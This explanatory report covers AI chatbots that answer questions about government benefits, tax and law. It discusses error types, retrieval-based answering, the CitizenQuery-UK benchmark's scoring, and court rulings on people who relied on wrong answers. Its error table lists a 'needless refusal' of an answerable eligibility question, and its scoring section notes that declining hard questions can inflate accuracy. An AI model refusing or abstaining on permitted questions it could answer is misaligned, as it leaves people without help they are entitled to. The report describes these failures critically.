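# AI tools that answer questions about laws and entitlements: how reliable they are and how they are tested before public launch

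## The tools, the questions people ask them, and the kinds of error

For the past two decades, most people have used search engines and official websites to find out what they can claim from the government, what they owe and what they must do. Many now ask an AI system and read the answer it writes. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) defines a citizen query as a question that a person asks about government policies, guidance or services that bear on their own circumstances. "Can I get help with childcare costs?" is a citizen query, but "Which department collects income tax?" is not, because the answer is the same for everybody.

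These questions are hard because the answers depend on personal circumstances. An official page is written for everyone, so it is full of conditions such as "if you are under 18" or "if you are not a citizen", and readers have to find the ones that apply to them. People who ask a chatbot often don't know which circumstances matter, and leave out the decisive one. The answer also depends on where they live. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *CIVI* that it can change with the country and the level of government responsible, so a system that does well on federal rules may do badly on a city's. Rules also change over time, and Majithia and colleagues expect changes to the British government's website to make their reference answers out of date almost as soon as they release them.

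### Scripted chatbots, official assistants and general-purpose assistants

Government websites had chatbots well before they had language models. In these older, rule-based tools, staff write every message in advance and a decision tree picks which one to display. USAGov, the US government's public information service, put a chatbot named Sam on three of its web pages in February 2019 and listed responses to typed questions as a feature for later versions (USAGov, 2019). A script can contain a mistake or an outdated rule, but an official can read every message the tool can display. The usual problem is that the script has no branch for the user's question.

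A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue a passage with likely words. It composes a new answer each time, so nobody has read the answer before the user does. An official assistant is a tool of this kind that a public body offers under its own name. Examples include Britain's GOV.UK Chat and New York City's MyCity chatbot, which was an early one. The US government opened America.gov in September 2026 to answer questions about benefits, fees, deadlines and eligibility (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*). A general-purpose assistant is a commercial chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which people use for recipes and homework as well as for tax.

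General-purpose assistants are widely used. The Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that about four in ten use chatbots to search for information. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports OpenAI data showing that about one in five consumer ChatGPT messages sought information.

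It is harder to establish how much of this concerns government. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) sorted some 14.7 million interactions with Google's AI products from two weeks in April 2026 and compared what Americans ask about with how they spend their time. Government services and civic obligations made up almost twenty times as large a share of non-work conversations as of non-work waking hours. The ratio is high partly because people spend so little time on these things, and it doesn't show how many questions they ask about them. According to *4 ways Gemini makes administrative chores quick and easy* (Armstrong, 2026), licences, fines, fees and taxes made up 40.1% of the government conversations and social services 15.4%. About half of the government conversations took place outside office hours.

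JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a British survey of 3,287 people. Of these, 1,428 reported a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had used an AI chatbot for help, information or advice about it. The researchers recruited respondents through an online survey platform, whose members are probably more comfortable with software than the average person with a dispute.

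Official tools vary widely in scale. GOV.UK Chat handled just over 15,000 questions from 7,800 people in the weeks after its quiet release in March 2026, most often about tax, driving and benefits, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The IRS, the US tax agency, had 11 voice bots and two chatbots for taxpayers by June 2025. It counted nearly 25 million sessions with them in the 2025 filing season, up from about 5 million a year earlier, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US government's audit office, the GAO. Session counts don't measure how often taxpayers got an answer or whether it was correct. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the Treasury's inspector general for tax found the IRS's data on its chatbots' performance unreliable.

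### How an assistant arrives at an answer

A language model can answer from its training alone. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts text well. Those numbers hold whatever the model has absorbed about a maternity grant, for example, with no dependable record of which page it came from or when. Answers based on training alone can't reflect rule changes made after training ends. The model will also write fluently on points where it has absorbed nothing reliable, which is usually called hallucination. In *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the British government warns users of its own tool that AI tools can "confidently provide false information".

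Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) runs a search before the model answers. GOV.UK Chat works this way, and its builders describe the steps in Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and in an official technical record, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*.

1. The team removes documents likely to contain personal data and splits the rest, about 100,000 pages, into roughly 700,000 passages along the pages' own headings.
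2. A separate model turns each passage into a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they have few words in common. When a department updates a page, the publishing system sends the new version to the index.
3. A user types a question. The system converts it into numbers in the same way and picks out the passages whose numbers lie closest, so "I've lost my job, what can I get?" can find a page on unemployment benefits. A further ranking favours current and authoritative documents.
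4. The system gives the language model the question and the chosen passages, and instructs it to rely on them and ignore what it learned in training.
5. The model writes an answer, a second automatic check screens it, and the user sees it with links to the pages behind it.

An answer is grounded if the retrieved passages support every statement in it. Grounding guards against made-up statements and, as long as the index is current, against outdated rules. It doesn't help when the search retrieves too little. Suppose a page gives an income limit under one heading and an exception under another. The system stores these as two passages, and a question about income may retrieve only the one with the limit. The answer can then match the retrieved passage exactly and still omit the exception. The instruction to ignore training also has limits, because it doesn't remove what the model learned in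 training.

General-purpose assistants often search the open web in a similar way. The model usually decides whether to search, and Liu and colleagues warn that a model that skips the search may answer from outdated information.

### From statute to guidance to answer

Even a perfect search of official guidance finds only a shortened version of the law. The statute and the regulations under it set out an entitlement in full, with defined terms, exceptions and cross-references, and a short phrase may depend on a definition many pages away. Officials write guidance in plain language for the general reader, so unusual cases get a brief mention or none. The assistant then shortens the guidance further. DSIT's record describes GOV.UK Chat as a tool that "re-articulates" existing content into concise responses tailored to the question.

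Either the guidance or the assistant can leave out a condition. Someone who follows the link under an answer can find a condition the assistant left out, but not one the guidance left out, because the linked page won't have it either.

Tests that mark answers against guidance also miss gaps in that guidance. Majithia and colleagues treat the text of the government website as the one authoritative source for a citizen query. This is a practical way to build a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with reference answers for scoring and comparing systems), but an answer that repeats a gap in the guidance counts as correct.

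### One question, six errors

The Heating Grant is an invented benefit in an invented region, Northland. It pays 400 a year to households with an income below 20,000. Households with a child under five are exempt from the income limit. Until last April, only households with a child under two were exempt. Neighbouring Southland has a grant of the same name, with a limit of 18,000 and no exemption.

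A tenant with a three-year-old asks an AI tool, "I rent a flat in Northland and we live on 22,000 a year. Can I get the Heating Grant?" She is entitled to the grant, but she doesn't mention her child because she doesn't know it's relevant. A good answer would give the income limit and the exception, and ask whether she has a child under five. The table shows six bad answers, and whether an examiner who checked each statement against the official rules would object.

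| Error | What the assistant answers | Would a fact-by-fact check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "Only homeowners can claim the Heating Grant." | Yes |
| Omission | "The income limit is 20,000, and your income is above it." | No, both statements are true |
| Outdated rule | "The only households exempt from the limit are those with a child under two." | Only if the examiner has the current rules |
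| Wrong jurisdiction | "The limit is 18,000, with no exceptions." | Only if the examiner uses Northland's rules |
| Failure to ask for a needed fact | "For a household with no young children, 22,000 is too much to qualify." | No, the statement is true |
| Needless refusal | "I can't discuss individual eligibility. Please contact the grant office." | No, it contains no claim about the grant |

An omission is a missing condition, exception, threshold or step that makes an otherwise true answer misleading. A related error is failing to ask, where the assistant accounts for the exception but assumes the fact it depends on. An attentive reader might notice that assumption in the words "no young children" and object. An omission gives her no such clue, so she doesn't apply, loses 400 a year, and will probably never find out.

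Several of these errors have been documented. The Open Data Institute, the London research body where Majithia works, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wrongly described a court order as essential for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. In an answer to a pregnant woman, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrongly listed the Sure Start Maternity Grant as available in Scotland. The same model gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without asking for its legal form, which determines which return is due and when. Both models are small by current standards, so these cases are weak evidence of how often leading assistants make such errors.

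### What the scores count

Researchers do check answers fact by fact, mostly by machine. In Majithia and colleagues' method, a language model splits an answer into single claims. The same model then acts as an automated judge (a model that scores other models' answers against a reference) and marks each claim as supported or not. The answer's precision is the share of its claims that are supported, so omissions do not lower it.

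To penalise missing content, the researchers add a second measure, recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference answer, capped at 1. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. An answer can still omit an exception and get a perfect score, because the formula counts supported claims without checking whether each reference fact appears. Suppose the reference for the Heating Grant has four facts: it pays 400 a year, the limit is 20,000, the limit does not apply if there is a child under five, and applications close on 31 March. An assistant gives the amount, the limit and the closing date, and adds that 22,000 is over the limit. All four claims follow from the reference, so precision and recall are both 4/4, and the answer gets a perfect score without the one fact the tenant needed.

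Testers therefore also need to check whether an answer is complete, meaning that it contains every condition, exception and step the person needs. The Government Digital Service lists completeness separately from factual accuracy among its criteria for GOV.UK Chat.

Accuracy is the share of answers judged correct, which depends on what the examiner accepts. Liu and colleagues use multiple-choice questions with eight options, one or more of them correct. They give credit only for choosing exactly the correct set, reasoning that a partly correct answer can still mislead. Under that rule, an answer that leaves out a condition is wrong if the condition was among the options. The same assistant will tend to score higher if examiners check only whether its answers contain anything false.

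A system abstains when it declines a question or replies that it does not know the answer. Abstention protects the user from a guess, but it is a loss to the user when a sound answer was available. GOV.UK Chat is designed to decline questions outside government guidance (Government Digital Service, 2026), and it gives a partial answer when the guidance covers only part of a question. The answer rate is the share of questions within a tool's scope that it answers. Because a cautious tool can raise its accuracy by declining hard questions, an accuracy figure is difficult to interpret without an answer rate. Majithia and colleagues report abstentions separately and exclude them before scoring the facts.

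Automated judges make it practical to score thousands of answers, but their marks need to be checked against human marks. Majithia and colleagues did this for a sample of 100 outputs and found only minor differences over which claims had support. A judge may also favour text from its own model, so they flag the score of Llama 3.1 8B, which served as both a judge and one of the systems tested. Even a judge that agrees with human markers can give wrong marks if the reference answer is wrong. If the reference answer for the Heating Grant still has the exception at age two, for example, the judge will mark the correct answer wrong.

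## Court rulings and legal doctrine: what happens to a person who relies on a wrong answer

The harm from a wrong answer depends on whether it understates or overstates what a person is entitled to. In the Heating Grant example, the tenant does not claim and loses money she is entitled to. If the assistant had wrongly told her that she qualified, she might have received the grant for a while and then faced a demand to repay it. Courts and tribunals in the US, Britain and Canada have ruled on whether people who rely on a wrong answer can hold the provider to it. Most of these cases involve human officials, but the rulings are the natural starting point for a dispute over an AI tool.

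### What people lose

People who are wrongly told that they qualify for a benefit usually receive the money and later have to repay it. The agency may collect this overpayment debt by cutting later payments. Someone who underpays tax because of a wrong answer owes the unpaid tax plus interest, and sometimes a penalty. In *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), LITRG, a British group concerned with tax for people on low incomes, reports asking GOV.UK Chat whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister. The tool answered that it would not. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so the giver may owe tax.

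People who are wrongly told they don't qualify for a benefit don't claim it. They lose the payments for as long as they stay misinformed, and if they apply later, a limit on backdating can stop them from recovering everything they missed. They rarely complain because, unlike claimants who are overpaid and told to repay, they get no letter and have no decision to appeal. They often discover the mistake by chance. In one US government example, a sick 22-year-old learns that she was misinformed when she reads an article a year later. An agency that judges its assistant by complaints will probably miss most of these losses.

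A wrong answer can also persuade someone that an unlawful act is lawful. New York City's MyCity chatbot gave businesses advice of this kind. A person who acts on such advice may be fined, or sued by an employee or tenant. The employee or tenant had no part in the conversation, so the government's mistake is a poor reason for them to lose their rights.

### Holding the US government to its answer

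Estoppel is a legal rule that stops people from going back on a statement after someone else has relied on it and been harmed as a result. Private parties use it against each other, but it has rarely succeeded against the US government.

Schweiker v. Hansen (1981), which the Social Security Administration (SSA) republished as *SSR 81-29c* (1981), began with a conversation of about 15 minutes. On 12 June 1974 a woman asked Don Connelly, an SSA field representative, whether she could get "mother's insurance benefits". He wrongly told her she couldn't, and she left without filing a written application. Under the SSA's internal manual, staff were supposed to recommend a written application to anyone unsure of their eligibility, but Connelly didn't. In May 1975 she learned that she was eligible. She applied and received arrears for the preceding 12 months, the most the statute allowed, then also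 asked for the 12 months before the conversation.

Two lower courts sided with her, but the Supreme Court reversed them. Congress had limited the benefit to people who file an application, a valid regulation required the application to be in writing, and courts must respect the conditions that Congress sets on public money. Connelly's error fell short of "affirmative misconduct", and she could have fixed the problem at any time by applying. The manual had no legal force. The Court suggested that he may have made the mistake because he didn't know about a recent amendment or because she told him too little, and AI assistants are prone to both problems.

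Nine years later, in Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a wrong answer given in writing. Charles Richmond, a Navy welder, had retired on a federal disability annuity because of impaired eyesight. He would lose the annuity if he earned at least 80% of his old job's current pay. Until 1982 this applied only if he reached the limit two years in a row, but Congress then changed the test to a single year. In 1986 Richmond had the chance to work overtime as a school bus driver, and he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist told him the repealed two-year rule and gave him an outdated official form that stated it. Richmond earned $19,936 that year, which put him over the limit, and lost six months of annuity, worth $3,993.

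The Court ruled against him on constitutional grounds. Under the Appropriations Clause, money may leave the Treasury only as a statute allows, and the statute denied Richmond these payments. If officials could bind the Treasury by what they told people, they could undo a restriction by advising the public that it didn't apply. The Court did not say that estoppel could never succeed, but noted that it had never upheld such a claim for public money. Richmond also could not have sued for compensation instead, because the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some suits over officials' wrongdoing, excludes misrepresentation.

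Justice Stevens agreed with the result but said the constitutional argument was irrelevant. In his view, Congress appropriates money for whole programmes, and the dispute was only about the rules for running one. Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, dissented, pointing out that Richmond had asked the right questions and relied on an official publication.

The majority also argued that if the government had to pay for its mistakes, it would give less advice and control it more tightly, and that people who can't afford private advisers would suffer most. This argument is directly relevant to official assistants, but the Court gave no data to support its prediction.

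Figures from the two cases can be combined to illustrate how much a wrong "no" can cost. The Hansen opinion doesn't give the amount of her benefit, so this example uses Richmond's annuity of $665.50 a month with Hansen's 12-month limit on arrears. If a claimant has already been eligible for a year when she asks about the benefit and applies that day, she receives $7,986 in arrears. If she is told she isn't eligible and applies a year later, she still receives $7,986, but for the second year. She loses the first year's $7,986, and each further month of delay costs her another $665.50.

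Congress dealt with this problem in 1989. Under the Social Security Administration's *Deemed Filing Date Based on Misinformation*, someone who failed to apply because of misinformation can have their application treated as if they had filed it on the day they received the wrong answer, or on the day they became eligible if that came later. Incomplete information also counts as misinformation if the employee who gave it knew, or should have known, the facts that made it incomplete. For example, a 22-year-old asked about disability insurance, and an SSA employee told her that she had too few quarters of work without considering the special rule for people who become disabled before 31.

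It is doubtful whether this relief would cover a chatbot's answer. The misinformation must come from an SSA employee in response to a specific request. The Social Security Administration's *Misinformation* (2023), part of its staff manual, excludes general information on the agency's website because such material does not cover exceptions or complex issues. Neither text mentions chatbots. A user could argue that a chatbot's reply is more like an interview than a web page because it answers a particular person's question, but the requirement that the information come from an "employee" would still count against her. The rule also generally excludes information from other government agencies, which would be a further obstacle if another agency ran the chatbot. Richmond faced a similar difficulty, as the board that first heard his appeal noted that the Navy, not the agency that paid his annuity,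 had misinformed him.

A taxpayer who relies on a wrong answer may avoid penalties but still owes the tax. Section 6404(f) of the Internal Revenue Code requires the IRS to cancel a penalty that results from wrong written advice by one of its officers or employees. The taxpayer must have asked in writing, supplied accurate information and reasonably relied on the reply. Cauble (2025), in *Exceptional Cases*, adds that the IRS's own manual allows relief after wrong oral advice, and that some penalties don't apply to a taxpayer who acted with reasonable cause and in good faith. Reliance on informal guidance can support that defence but doesn't guarantee it. The Tax Court, for example, rejected the defence in the case of a lawyer who claimed to have relied on a tax form's instructions. A taxpayer who overpays because of a wrong answer gets no extra time to correct the return.

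People who used private software or a general-purpose assistant are in an even weaker position. Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025) describes a company that blamed purchased software for its reporting failures. The Tax Court found the record unclear about what had gone wrong and whether the company's own input errors had caused it. According to the tax law firm Wood LLP, the Taxpayer Advocate Service, a unit within the IRS, says that relying on AI tax advice without checking it with a professional is unlikely to count as reasonable.

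### Overpaid Universal Credit and the case of K

British benefit claimants once had to repay an overpayment only if they had misrepresented or failed to disclose a material fact, according to Spicker in *Discretion in overpayment recovery*. Since 2013 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has had a general power to recover overpayments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, including those caused by its own mistakes, which it calls official error. But the statute says that the minister "may" recover the money. CPAG (2025), a child poverty charity, stresses in a template letter for advisers that this leaves a choice in each case.

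The government had assured Parliament that in many cases of official error it did not intend to recover the money. But according to Public Law Project's *Note on R (K) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2023), the Department for Work and Pensions recorded 337,000 official-error overpayments of Universal Credit in 2020–21 and waived recovery of about 10 (rounded to the nearest ten).

The Public Law Project, a legal charity, represented K, a working single mother who cares for two disabled sons. The Department for Work and Pensions paid her extra amounts for the younger son because he was in full-time education, but he was also doing a type of apprenticeship that ended her entitlement. K had told the department everything it needed to know and repeatedly asked whether the payments were right, and officials assured her they were. After 18 months the department told her that she owed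 £8,623.20. It could have started recovering the debt by deducting just over £50 a month from her benefit, and at that rate repayment would take about 14 years.

A tribunal judge found that K had taken all reasonable steps, but the judge had no power to cancel the debt. The DWP apologised and accepted that she had done nothing wrong, but still decided to recover the money. Officials wrongly told her that they had no discretion to waive it. After her lawyers threatened court action, the department considered and refused a waiver three times.

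K won in the High Court in February 2023. Mrs Justice Steyn found the three refusals unlawful because officials had not properly considered how the overpayment arose or whether K had acted in good faith. She also found that recovery would breach K's legitimate expectation. Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, a public body may have to stand by a statement about someone's position if going back on it would be unfair. The statement must be clear and unambiguous, and Doughty Street Chambers' *DWP overpayment waiver scheme unlawful* reports that the judge found the DWP's assurances to K met this test. It made no difference that the officials had misunderstood the law.

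K succeeded where Richmond had failed largely because the law said the DWP "may" collect the debt. The DWP could therefore choose not to collect it without breaking a statute, whereas paying Richmond would have broken one. In his concurring opinion in Richmond, Justice White saw a similar "world of difference" between stopping the government from using a discretionary power and ordering it to violate a statute. By the same reasoning, K's victory protects people who have already received money, but it gives no obvious help to people who didn't claim because they were given a wrong answer, since they would need a payment that the backdating rules may forbid.

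Even people with a case like K's have to persuade the DWP that they had a legitimate expectation or argue it in the High Court. In 2025 the Upper Tribunal held in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v IL (ESA)* that claimants can appeal to a tribunal only about the size of an overpayment like hers, and that the ruling in K's case doesn't change this. K had help from an advice centre and a specialist legal charity, and CPAG's *Overpayments and ‘legitimate expectation’* calls her "a well-advised claimant".

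Someone who relied on GOV.UK Chat would have a harder case to make than K. The department that held K's claim gave her assurances after she had told it the facts and asked more than once. GOV.UK Chat draws its answers from published guidance and doesn't decide claims. A user who typed in every relevant fact and received a plain "yes" would have some basis for an argument, but a court would still have to accept that answer as the department's clear assurance about the user's own entitlement.

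### Canadian taxpayers and the airline's chatbot

Canadian taxpayers are responsible for the accuracy of their returns, whatever the revenue agency has told them. When the auditor general criticised the agency's call centres in October 2025, tax lawyer David Rotfleisch said in an interview carried by CJME that misadvised callers have "no recourse" over the tax itself. He said they can appeal interest or fees that result from the bad advice, and in his view they won't face penalties for gross negligence. This is one lawyer's summary, but it matches the American pattern, in which the tax stays due and only the extra charges can be contested.

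A private company's customer did better in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled on a wrong answer from the airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider requests after travel.

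Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction within a week. The airline refused. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link.

To establish negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that this caused him a loss. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Customers had no reason to know that one page was right and another wrong, or to check one against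 the other. Air Canada also invoked its contract terms but never produced them.

The tribunal put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the wrong answer. It calculated that Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and would have paid C$979.48 at the bereavement rate, so it awarded the difference of C$650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The ruling's simplest point, that a company can't disown its chatbot as a separate entity, is the easiest to apply to government. It is hard to see why a ministry could disown its own chatbot, and a citizen has no more reason than an airline passenger to check one official page against another. The finding of a duty of care is harder to apply, because the tribunal based it on the commercial relationship between a service provider and a consumer. A benefits office has no such relationship with claimants, so a court would have to find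 another basis for the duty. In the US, the Tort Claims Act would defeat such a claim against the federal government anyway.

The decision also carries limited weight. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada supplied no evidence about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal did not have to consider how much care an organization must take with a tool that composes its own answers.

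Damages on this measure would also help some claimants much more than others. A woman in Hansen's position could ask for all the benefits she missed. Richmond might have got nothing, because without the wrong advice he would have kept his annuity but turned down the overtime. His 1986 earnings were $7,442 above his average for the previous four years, which is more than the $3,993 in annuity payments he lost.

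### Simplified law and the people who rely on it

Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, two American law professors, have studied official assistants more closely than most legal scholars. Their main idea is "simplexity", which they define in *Simplexity* (2025) as presenting the law in clear and simple terms without pointing out its complexity or changing the law to reduce it. Readers take the simplified version to be the law, but the agency can still apply the full rules.

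Their chief example is the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, which asks a fixed series of questions and displays an answer written in advance. Cauble retells two of their cases. In one, an employee asks whether she can deduct the cost of an MBA. The tool asks whether the expense relates to employment that was "already established", a tricky legal question that looks like a simple factual one. She answers yes and gets a reply that seems to allow the deduction. Further down, the reply says that employees can no longer deduct such costs, which overrides the first part. In the other case, a student with a swimming scholarship tells the tool that all of it was payment for required services, because her award letter requires her to stay fit to compete. The tool replies that the scholarship is taxable, which may be wrong.

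Blank and Osofsky (2022), in *The Inequity of Informal Guidance*, argue that guidance that is too generous or too strict harms people without advisers. The IRS can ignore overly generous guidance in an audit, and people who know nothing else will follow overly strict guidance and overpay. A taxpayer with a lawyer can work from the statute and case law, claim the most favourable reasonable reading, and often escape a penalty even if the claim fails. Such a taxpayer can also pay the IRS for a letter ruling, which applies the law to a full statement of the facts. Cauble explains that the taxpayer can generally rely on this ruling.

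This argument rests on legal rules and worked cases and doesn't measure how many people lose money or how much. Cauble supports part of it with a 2021 IRS survey, in which lower-income taxpayers were more likely to trust the agency to help them understand their obligations. But people who pay for help may still get the simplified version. When Cauble asked 143 professional tax preparers what sources they would consult on a client's question, 59.4% named informal IRS guidance or the IRS website before she had mentioned any IRS publications.

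There is a good case for simplifying explanations of the law, and Blank and Osofsky accept much of it in *Automated Agencies*. Most people can't read a tax code, and without a short answer many would get none. A 2010 law requires federal agencies to write in plain language for this reason. Blank and Osofsky describe automated guidance as an inexpensive way to help people through complex rules, and they don't consider it uniquely problematic. But they worry that a tool that asks about someone's circumstances seems to have taken those circumstances into account.

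The Richmond majority, like Blank and Osofsky, appeals to the interests of people who can't afford advice. The Court feared that making the government liable for its mistakes would leave these people with less information, while Blank and Osofsky object that without liability they bear the cost of those mistakes. Relief from penalties is a possible compromise, since it costs the Treasury much less than paying benefits the statute doesn't authorize and spares people punishment for following an official tool's answer.

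The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent federal agency that advises on government procedure, commissioned a study from Blank and Osofsky and then made 20 recommendations in *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022). ACUS recommends that agencies consider whether good-faith reliance on a tool should protect a person from penalties, and that they announce their position prominently. It also recommends that agencies give users a dated written record of the conversation and a way to reach a human, and that they be open about the limits of an answer where the law is unsettled or depends heavily on the facts. None of the recommendations calls on agencies to pay benefits or forgo tax because of a wrong answer.

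ACUS adopted its recommendations in June 2022, before generative assistants were common, and some fit the newer tools badly. For example, ACUS recommends that agencies publish all of a tool's programmed questions and responses, which is feasible for the Interactive Tax Assistant but not for a language model. Cauble argues on fairness grounds that the IRS has little excuse for not standing behind its question-and-answer tool's answers, because it can foresee all of them. It would have a better excuse with a generative tool, whose answers it cannot all foresee.

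### What a disclaimer does

Agencies generally take the position that people may not rely on automated guidance, and many tools warn that their answers may be wrong. In the US, such a warning has little effect on what a person owes in tax or is entitled to, because the government isn't bound by the answer anyway. If a chatbot approves a business deduction, for example, the user can't force the IRS to accept it, according to Gizmodo. Osofsky's study recommended that chatbots make clear that their answers aren't legally binding. Blank and Osofsky found in *Automating Federal Agencies* that the tools often gave no clear notice of this, and that many of the officials in charge of them did not regard what the tools offered as law. The officials saw it only as "information", according to *Redesigning Automated Legal Guidance* in The Regulatory Review.

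A warning matters more where the outcome depends on whether the person acted reasonably. A taxpayer who asks for relief from a penalty has a weaker case if the tool displayed a warning to check its answer and she didn't. A disclaimer meant to protect users can therefore remove one of their few defences, unless the agency has agreed to treat good-faith reliance as an excuse. In Britain, a prominent warning would make it harder to show that the answer was a clear and unambiguous assurance. In a claim like Moffatt's, it would affect whether the reliance was reasonable. Air Canada's link to the correct rule didn't help the airline, but a link is a weaker warning than an explicit statement that the answer may be wrong.

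Someone who challenges a wrong answer also has to prove what the answer was. Moffatt had a screenshot. The SSA prefers written evidence of misinformation and won't accept a claimant's word alone. LITRG advises people who use GOV.UK Chat to take screenshots of its answers. A generative assistant may word its answer differently the next time, so a user who kept no copy depends on any record the operator kept.

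## Benchmarks of what models know about government guidance

People who rely on a wrong answer usually bear most of the loss themselves, so it matters how often assistants get the rules wrong. The simplest test is to ask a language model a fixed set of questions and have it answer without searching. This measures what the model learned about government guidance in training, and it approximates the answers people get from a chatbot that doesn't search.

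### The questions in CitizenQuery-UK

Majithia and colleagues released CitizenQuery-UK in February 2026 and describe it as the first benchmark for citizen queries. It contains 22,066 questions with reference answers, covering all 16 subject areas on the GOV.UK home page. The researchers downloaded 2,781 pages and gave the text to Qwen 2.5 72B, a language model from Alibaba. For each question, the model generated a persona with an age group, occupation, income level and home region, wrote a question that person might ask, and answered it using only the page. Machine-written questions tend to be tidier than real ones, so the researchers modelled the style on online forum posts, mainly from Reddit.

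The model had instructions to ask only about "definite information" and to avoid words such as "may" and "might". These questions are easier to mark, but the rule probably also left fewer questions whose correct answer is "it depends", where omitting a condition does the most harm.

Three people checked the same 100 pairs twice, less than half a percent of the dataset. In one muddled example from the paper, an employer whose persona is under 18 asks how to get help from the tax authority with an employee's refund. The reference answer tells her that the refund typically takes three weeks but "can take up to 10 days" if she provides her bank details. An assistant that stated the timing correctly could lose marks against this reference.

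### From an answer to a score

A small classifier first identifies abstentions, which include refusals, admissions of ignorance and replies that only dispute the question's premise, but not answers that carry a disclaimer. In a human check, it mistook about one valid answer in 150 for an abstention. Llama 3.1 8B then splits the remaining answers into claims and checks them against the reference, as described earlier.

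With K for the facts in the reference, C for the claims in the answer and S for the supported claims, the formulas for the score and for a separate measure of verbosity are:

- Precision = S ÷ C
- Rec@K = S ÷ K, capped at 1
- F1@K = 2 × Precision × Rec@K ÷ (Precision + Rec@K)
- Verbosity (ΔK) = C − K

Majithia and colleagues chose F1@K to penalise repetition and padding, but repetition can raise the score because each restatement of a correct fact adds to S, the count of supported claims. Padding lowers the score only if the judge marks the extra claims as unsupported.

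Suppose a reference has four facts, and an answer makes eight claims, six of them supported. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75. Recall is 6/4, which the cap reduces to 1, so F1@K is 0.86. The score would still be 0.86 if the six supported claims only restated three of the facts and the answer omitted the fourth, an exemption that would have changed the result. If recall counted the reference facts that appear in the answer, it would be 3/4, and the score would drop to 0.75.

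The verbosity measure doesn't detect the problem either, because a long answer can still leave out the decisive fact. Majithia and colleagues read a negative figure as a sign of omission, but in this example it is +4.

### How eleven models scored

Seven models answered the 7,355 questions in the first public part of the dataset, and four ChatGPT models answered a sample of 500. The table gives the models' results without example questions, except for the last column, which gives each model's mean score after the researchers had shown it three sample questions with answers.

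| Model | Mean F1@K | Median F1@K | Abstentions | Surplus claims per answer | Mean F1@K with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.38% | 16.6 | 0.863 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.923 | 0.16% | 6.7 | 0.840 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (also the judge) | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.71% | 8.4 | 0.797 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.829 | 0.923 | 0.00% | 6.6 | 0.860 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.80% | 5.4 | 0.803 |
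| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.20% | 14.2 | 0.820 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.810 | 0.960 | 0.20% | 14.0 | 0.780 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.797 | 0.933 | 0.22% | 11.8 | 0.754 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.787 | 0.938 | 0.60% | 7.5 | 0.800 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.786 | 0.927 | 0.40% | 8.5 | 0.797 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 1.37% | 5.7 | 0.799 |

The Open Data Institute draws four conclusions from these results. The first is that open and closed models, large and small, can all do the job, so governments should avoid tying themselves to one supplier. The close scores fit this advice, but the test doesn't detect omissions, which may make the models look more alike than they are.

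Its second conclusion, that inconsistency undermines trust, has better support. Every model's mean is below its median because a minority of very poor answers lowers the average. ChatGPT 5.2 has a median of 0.956, a mean of 0.810 and a standard deviation of 0.33, roughly what would result if 85% of its answers scored about 0.95 and the rest scored zero. A zero means that the judge found no supported claim, perhaps because the answer was wrong or because the model understood the question differently from the reference. In one plain error that the Open Data Institute cites, GPT-OSS-20B told someone caring for a child whose parents had died that they could get Guardian's Allowance only as the guardian of a child who had died.

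F1@K weights every claim equally, so a wrong phone number lowers the score as much as a wrong income limit. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how much money users would lose.

The institute's third conclusion is that models write too much, and that making them write less sometimes makes them less accurate. With the three examples, six models made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower. But the average over all eleven models fell by only 0.003, and five models scored higher. A shorter answer can also lower F1@K simply because it has fewer claims to count toward the cap on recall. The institute suggests that the shorter answers drew on information from across the web instead of official sources, but the test doesn't show where unsupported claims came from.

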